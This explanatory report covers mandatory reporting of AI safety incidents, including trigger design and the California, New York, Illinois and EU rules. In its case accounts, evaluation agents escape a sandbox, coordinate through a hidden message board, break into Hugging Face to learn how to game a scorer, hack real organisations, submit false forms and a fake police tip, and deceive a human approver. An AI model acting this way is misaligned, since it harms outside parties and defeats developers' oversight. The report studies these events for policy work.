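# Mandatory reporting of AI safety events: when safety constraints are tested, enforced or relaxed

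## What is an AI safety event?

A duty to report AI safety events requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong with a model's safety or, in some versions, when something nearly did. California's duty applies from January 2026 and New York's from January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the new American rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The European Union's AI Act also contains such a duty. Most of these rules start from serious harm, such as deaths or very large damage to property. The open question is how much earlier a report should come, and in particular whether developers should also have to report when a safety limit on a model is challenged, when the limit works, and when they decide to loosen it.

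### Models, agents and their developers

A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts using text, images and computer code until it can answer questions or write software. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to experiment to find out what it can do. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each law sets its own threshold of computing power or money. Anthropic's policy framework, which is behind a draft federal bill, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

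An agent is a model with the means to act. The fullest official definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines agents as systems that take in information from an environment and act on their own towards a specified goal. They usually consist of a model plus software that gives it tools, and one system may contain several sub-agents. Most of the 2026 events that people argue about involve agents, because an agent can file a form or move money by itself, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person relies on it.

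Developers study their models through evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can or will do. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, and testers may switch protections off to see the full extent of those abilities. Much of this happens out of public view. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A developer's safety framework is the public document that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. California requires large developers to publish one.

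### Safeguards

A safety constraint is any limit meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. A safeguard is a measure that puts that limit into effect. Some safeguards are trained into the model. For example, developers reward it during training for refusing certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. These refusals are learned tendencies and can fail when a user finds the right wording, so developers also add filters. These are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what they recognise as dangerous.

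Agents need physical and organisational limits as well. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, typically without internet access, where an agent can make mistakes without harming anyone else. Access limits restrict an agent to the files, tools and network addresses its task requires. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Under monitoring, people or programs watch what the agent does and can stop it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes one method from the same guidance, which is to plant "canaries", markers that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds.

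Company commitments are constraints too. A developer may promise in its safety framework not to release a model above some level of risk until particular protections are in place. Such a promise depends on management keeping it, not on a technical control, which makes it the easiest kind of constraint to relax without anyone outside noticing.

### Tests, enforcement and relaxation

A constraint is tested when a planned evaluation, a user looking for a way around it, or the model itself challenges it. Hoefer (2026) describes a case of the last kind in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had assigned a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a live State Department website, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed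 none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

A safety constraint is enforced when a safeguard acts. For example, a filter might block a user's request for help breaking into a hospital's network, and the developer might then close the user's account. Stopping a training run because a monitor raised an alarm is also enforcement, on a much larger scale.

Relaxation is a decision to weaken a constraint, suspend it or grant an exception to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity to measure how well the company's models could attack computer systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as part of the set-up for the evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Switching off a filter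 for such a test is not in itself misconduct, because the filter would hide the ability the test is meant to measure.

These words describe what happened to a limit. Harm to people, property or institutions is a separate matter, and can occur with or without a breach. An incident, in the broad sense, is an event that caused harm or breached a control. The visa applications were an incident in this sense because they breached a control, although no harm was reported. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

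### Harm-based and constraint-based triggers

Every reporting law needs a trigger, the condition that starts the duty to report. A harm-based trigger applies when someone is hurt or something is damaged. A constraint-based trigger applies when a safety constraint is tested or enforced, or when the developer relaxes it.

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased bookkeeping agent. The dummy bank that the agent is meant to use keeps crashing, so on Friday a manager approves an exception that lets the agent read the company's real account until Monday, but not make payments. On Saturday the agent, which has been told only to reconcile invoices, prepares a $40,000 payment to a supplier. A monitoring program detects the payment, cancels it before any money leaves the account, and shuts down the run.

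Under a harm-based trigger, the developer has nothing to report, because nobody lost anything. A constraint-based law could require up to three reports, covering Friday's exception (a relaxation), the attempted payment (a test) and the shutdown (an enforcement). Lawmakers can require any of these reports without the others. Only the report on the exception would reach the authority before the agent had done anything wrong.

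Suppose instead that the monitor fails and the supplier receives the $40,000. There is now harm, but whether a harm-based law applies still depends on its threshold. California, New York and Illinois all list catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena count three of the four listed events as requiring actual harm of some kind, and they object that if reports are required only after mass harm, the government will learn little that it would not have learned anyway. The objection is strong for catastrophes, which are hard to hide, but weaker for a low harm threshold, since a modest loss at one firm might well stay private without a duty to report it.

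Constraint-based triggers also have gaps. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient falls ill, the incident may not have involved any safeguard. Tying reports to a developer's own limits can also discourage developers from setting and monitoring them, because those with many closely watched limits would have more to report than those with few rules and poor monitoring. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in tying reports to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, since companies would have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

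### Competing definitions

The most widely used vocabulary starts from harm. It comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

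- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. A serious AI incident requires graver harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with elements of a system's design, training and operating context. Under that wording, a switched-off filter could count as a hazard, as could many other things. The word "plausibly" works in a shared vocabulary that leaves each country to choose its own scope, but it would work poorly in a law with penalties.

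American federal usage has moved from harm towards constraints. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a category of "AI-induced incidents", in which an AI system caused harm, in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at NIST, the standards institute. Five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's oversight or the limits the operator set on the task. Such an incident "may or may not affect an external party". A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The visa applications seem to qualify as a control incident, as Hoefer also thinks, and the invented Saturday payment would probably be a near miss, because the monitor acted in time.

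Under this definition, tricking a model into misbehaving is not a control incident, because the agencies treat the model's action as instructed. The definition also excludes cases where a filter works as intended or a manager decides to suspend one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

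Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Their working definition counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD classifies them as hazards and the American agencies put them in a separate category alongside incidents. A statistic on "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

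### Reports, publications and summaries

Reporting an event to an authority is different from publishing it. NIST, NSA and CISA list "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as separate practices. The separation makes sense because a report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired. An argument for telling a regulator about every relaxed safeguard therefore does not by itself justify telling the public.

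A report can also be mandatory or voluntary. The October guidance asks developers to meet their existing legal duties and, beyond these, to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, though a law could require it.

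A report of a single event, which describes what happened on a particular day, also differs from a periodic summary. A summary might list, every quarter, the risks a developer sees in its internal use of models, or the number of requests its filters blocked. It is of little use to anyone who needs to act within days. Arnold and Llerena nevertheless favour periodic reports for much of the information about unreleased models, partly because they cost less and take away the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

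Finally, incident reporting can be confused with information sharing. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes reporting as a formal, generally one-way notification to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It describes sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, which depends on trust and does not wait for an event. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It would leave near misses mostly to such voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The distinction between reporting and sharing is sound, but how to handle near misses is a separate question,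 and on that the Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports.

### What a report is for

Speed matters most when a report is meant to support an emergency response. An authority that hears within hours can warn other possible victims and decide whether to step in. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents, the developer could send a short early notice and provide the details after investigating. The notice helps only if the recipient can act on it, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not create that ability.

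Learning from reports is slower, and readers with that aim want many events, including small ones, with enough detail to show which safeguards fail repeatedly and why. Arnold and Llerena stress that companies know more about their models than governments do. A stream of reports on tests and near misses would narrow that gap even if no single report led to any action.

Accountability means that someone answers for what happened, through a penalty, a lawsuit or an order to change. It can change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

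Accountability and learning are conflicting goals. To avoid repeating a failure, other developers need a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this account could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor, and a company that expects its report to end up in court will keep it short. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both goals are rare, and they conclude that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

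## How did the incidents of 2026 become known?

Most of the public evidence about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them, and those companies largely decided when to release it. But in the best-known case, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI only later realised that its own agents were responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

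The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation were supposed to stay inside a sandbox. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says they reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, where they downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used an account at a second company, which OpenAI has not named.

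Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It cut off the attacker on 13 July and published a notice on 16 July. By then it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but not whose it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but its notice described the model behind them as unknown.

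On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents' activity on the company's research network, but at first nobody there connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

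Publication came only one day after discovery, but OpenAI also lists earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

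Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. It adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This seems right, given what the staff did report. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes the software behind the crashed service, about the flaw the agents had used. In doing so, OpenAI followed the security industry's long-established routine for reporting software flaws, but it had no comparable routine for agents cooperating without permission.

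The public first heard of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune (2026). That was 71 days after the internal team's observation in May.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a research group, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

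Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differ. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks in their evaluation. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. The creators of the evaluation estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to trick the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up. Their account is better supported than OpenAI's. The difference matters because a developer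 who believed the agents were after the answers would hide the answers better, which would not have prevented this attack.

The investigation's terms were narrow, so its report is strong evidence about the agents but almost no evidence about OpenAI's failings. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune gives the whole period as 7 to 13 July.) This left out the warnings of May and the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents. They left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated, whether its planned fixes would help, and how training had produced the behaviour.

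OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important, and they state that it removed nothing important beyond the cuts marked in the report. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs the company's permission to return will feel the same pressure.

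The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. However, OpenAI was generous with access once the work had begun. It had planned a single two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, but invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps.

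According to The Decoder, METR has in mind larger investigations that would include tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that these could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's search through old logs

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and eventually reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside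 contractor had left the connection open.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. The hosting site's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about it until the review.

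In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in that the review had missed, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had skipped a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing to investigate the company's incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

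Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In its July post, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In its September post, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In July Anthropic had mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and in September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

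Anthropic says it kept the first analysis short in order to disclose quickly, and it published a week after starting the review, which is quick, so it would be unfair to treat these corrections simply as a failure. But anyone who read only the July post would have had a milder view of both the cause and the harm. Early reports need a follow-up, and the company's first explanation of why a model misbehaved deserves less trust than the dates the company reported.

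METR's terms at Anthropic are broader than those it had at OpenAI. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In late September, Anthropic's continuing search found cases of a different kind, in which models had interacted with real websites in ways nobody intended. The company published these cases on Friday 9 October. Two drew most of the attention, partly because the affected organisations were public bodies.

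The first incident involved 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that Anthropic told the department about them on Thursday 8 October. Anthropic's public account did not name the department. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the company left out the names of the outside bodies because some of them asked it to. The public learned which department it was from the *New York Times* and the department's officials.

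Sources disagree about the year the applications were filed. Hoefer places them all in 2026, as does HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but its dates are more specific and it attributes them to a State Department official. TVN24 gives no year, but it also lists the 19 August applications before the May one, which would fit August 2025. If the 2025 date is right, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

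The second case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a site that collects information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description in the area". A spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police department as saying that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

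Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true of the outcomes, since the State Department processed none of the applications and no detective saw the tip. In both cases, though, the recipient's own procedures prevented harm. On the same Friday, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, but it specified no penalty for failing to do so.

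### Cases that others brought to light

Some incidents became public because someone other than the developer or the victim observed them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research lab, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with reduced safeguards. KRDO reports that the models pressured a human approver while carrying out an unauthorized task. AISI said this was the first time it had seen deception this severe aimed at a real person without prompting, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluator that runs its own tests has its own records, so it does not have to wait for a developer to search old logs, but it sees only the models and situations it chooses to test.

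OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Transluce, an outside research lab, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's site by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. Outsiders can often see that an agent did something without being able to establish whose agent it was, as was the case for Hugging Face in July. TVN24 also lists intrusions by OpenAI's models into government websites in Australia.

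### How long each step took

The table gives dates for the cases with the fullest public record. "Event to detection" is the time from the first day of the event to the day the developer recognised that its models were involved.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Those affected told | Made public | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
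| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | By September | September | 6–8 months | Unclear |
| 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August 2025, or 2026 in some accounts | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | About 13 months, or 1–2 months | About 2 weeks |
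| One visa application (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | About 4 months | About 2 weeks |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened. Philadelphia's police did not hear about the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about a week. To avoid the other ten weeks, Anthropic would have had to check its test agents' actions as they happened or soon afterwards.

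The Hugging Face case has the shortest delay to detection in the table, in large part because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, kept records and published a notice, and its staff could confirm the match when OpenAI called. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so those break-ins could be discovered only through Anthropic's logs.

One disclosure also led to another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's first review, and the January break-in was discovered during preparations for METR's investigation. Anthropic then widened its search again and found the visa forms and the police tip. This is some of the best evidence that incident reports are useful to other developers, because one company's report led directly to discoveries at another. But it is only one chain of events, and the reports were voluntary.

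### Why the known cases give no rate

The record of these cases is not enough to determine how often frontier models get out of control, or which company's models do so most often.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was a single incident with about 700 agents, while one of Anthropic's incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target. The visa applications could be one case or 20. The rate also depends on what the count is divided by. Anthropic's July review found six runs that led to break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Adding the January case makes seven, and dividing by the 481 million transcripts of the wider scan lowers the rate to about one in 69 million. Neither rate is very informative, because the first search missed relevant transcripts and the second included huge amounts of material in which a break-in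 was never likely.

The table is an even less reliable basis for comparing companies. Anthropic has five of the six rows, but it also described its searches in more detail than any other company. A company that discloses nothing may have had no incidents, missed them because it didn't look, or found them and kept quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which. Ranking companies by their disclosures would therefore penalize those that search hardest. The disclosures are also an unreliable guide to trends over time. They cluster between July and October 2026, but the events go back at least to January, so the cluster partly reflects when people started looking.

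The cases show that at least this many incidents happened, and that at least two leading developers failed to notice some of theirs for weeks or months. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many runs each company had searched, by what method, and what it found, including when it found nothing. Companies do not have to disclose this, even when asked. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its authorised container, or whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it disclosed in July were the only ones, but there were others.

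## Which events must developers report today?

California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier AI safety in force during the incidents of 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports of almost exactly the same events as SB 53. The European Union's list of reportable events is different and in some respects wider. The federal government has demanded disclosure, but no federal law or rule yet requires it.

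### California's four critical safety incidents

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The developer of such a model must report every "critical safety incident". According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, there are four kinds:

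- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

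Two of these depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk", which is the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

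The injury conditions exclude some serious events. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model. It can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Under the weights clause, the developer does not have to report the theft until it has led to an injury, when a warning would be much less useful. The loss-of-control clause also requires an injury. The act does not define "loss of control", so a developer and the state could disagree about whether an agent that escaped for ten minutes was ever out of control.

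Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately create tests in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to deceive them, and without the exclusion they would have to consider a report whenever the model did so. The exclusion does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its programming ability.

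### What happens to a report in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, which is a weakness given how much Anthropic's account of its own break-ins changed between July and September.

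Members of the public can also file reports with the emergency office (Cal OES), through the same portal that its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides for developers. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore report an attack itself. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state's Attorney General can pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, a description detailed enough for other engineers to learn from would often identify the company.

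Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which the act classes a developer as "large". Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be fined under this provision. A start-up with plenty of investors and little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report a critical safety incident and owe no fine. New York and Illinois have the same gap.

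SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If a company promised in its framework to report every sandbox escape to the state, the Attorney General could sue it for failing to do so. A developer can therefore commit itself to reporting more than the four clauses require, though few lawyers would advise a client to accept the extra liability.

### The broader definitions that lawmakers dropped

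California nearly imposed much wider duties through SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had opposed the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

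SB 1047 would also have required developers to report an "AI safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The definition included a model acting on its own initiative instead of at a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An incident would have counted even if it hurt nobody, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

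New York's legislature passed a similar definition in 2025 in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists autonomous behaviour that no user requested and unauthorised access to weights among the reportable events. Neither had to cause injury, but as in SB 1047, the event had to indicate a risk of critical harm.

An amendment in 2026 replaced that text with California's four clauses. In its summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the change may ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. It probably does, but it also removed much of New York's constraint-based trigger shortly before a summer in which several models broke through their constraints without injuring anyone.

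### New York and Illinois

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and defines the same four kinds of critical safety incident in almost the same words. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office is called DIGIT, according to The Paypers, a financial technology news site, and large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

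New York's rules differ most from California's in the deadline. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that it did. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as in California.

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. An engineer might find logs on Monday suggesting that a model hid its activity from a monitor, and the company's lawyers might then take three weeks to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers decided. That argument is harder to make under a reasonable-belief test, because the period starts on Monday if the logs were convincing enough. New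 York's law joins its two starting points with "or" and does not specify which takes precedence. A court would probably choose the earlier one, since a company could otherwise extend its deadline by postponing the decision.

Neither version of the reporting deadline helps if the developer has not noticed the event. Anthropic did not learn of the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, and no state law requires a company to search its logs for incidents.

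In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI and the first to require independent safety audits. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says developers must report within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, says Illinois has the same penalties as New York and the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

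The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains California's four clauses and New York's test of reasonable belief, but without the alternative starting point. Reports go straight to the Attorney General, so the official who can sue the developer reads its account of what went wrong within three days. In New York, the receiving office only has to consider passing a report to the Attorney General. The Illinois bill's yearly audits begin in 2028 and check compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor would examine it only indirectly, through the framework's provisions for identifying and responding to incidents.

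KPMG's comparison of the three state statutes, *State AI Safety Laws*, shows that they differ little on what counts as an incident. On this point, the states resemble each other much more than any of them resembles the EU. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the statutes as an apparently coordinated set that is pulling American regulation towards the EU's AI Act. That description is reasonable for safety frameworks, where *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also finds an emerging consensus, but it fits incidents less well.

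### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
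- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the EU, one death can be enough for a serious incident, whether or not the developer had lost control of the system. A patient's death caused by a chatbot's wrong advice on a dose could therefore qualify. It probably would not be a critical safety incident in California, where one death counts only if it results from loss of control or from tampering with the weights. Conversely, a model that disables its developer's monitoring and then does nothing harmful might fall under California's deception clause without causing any of the four European outcomes.

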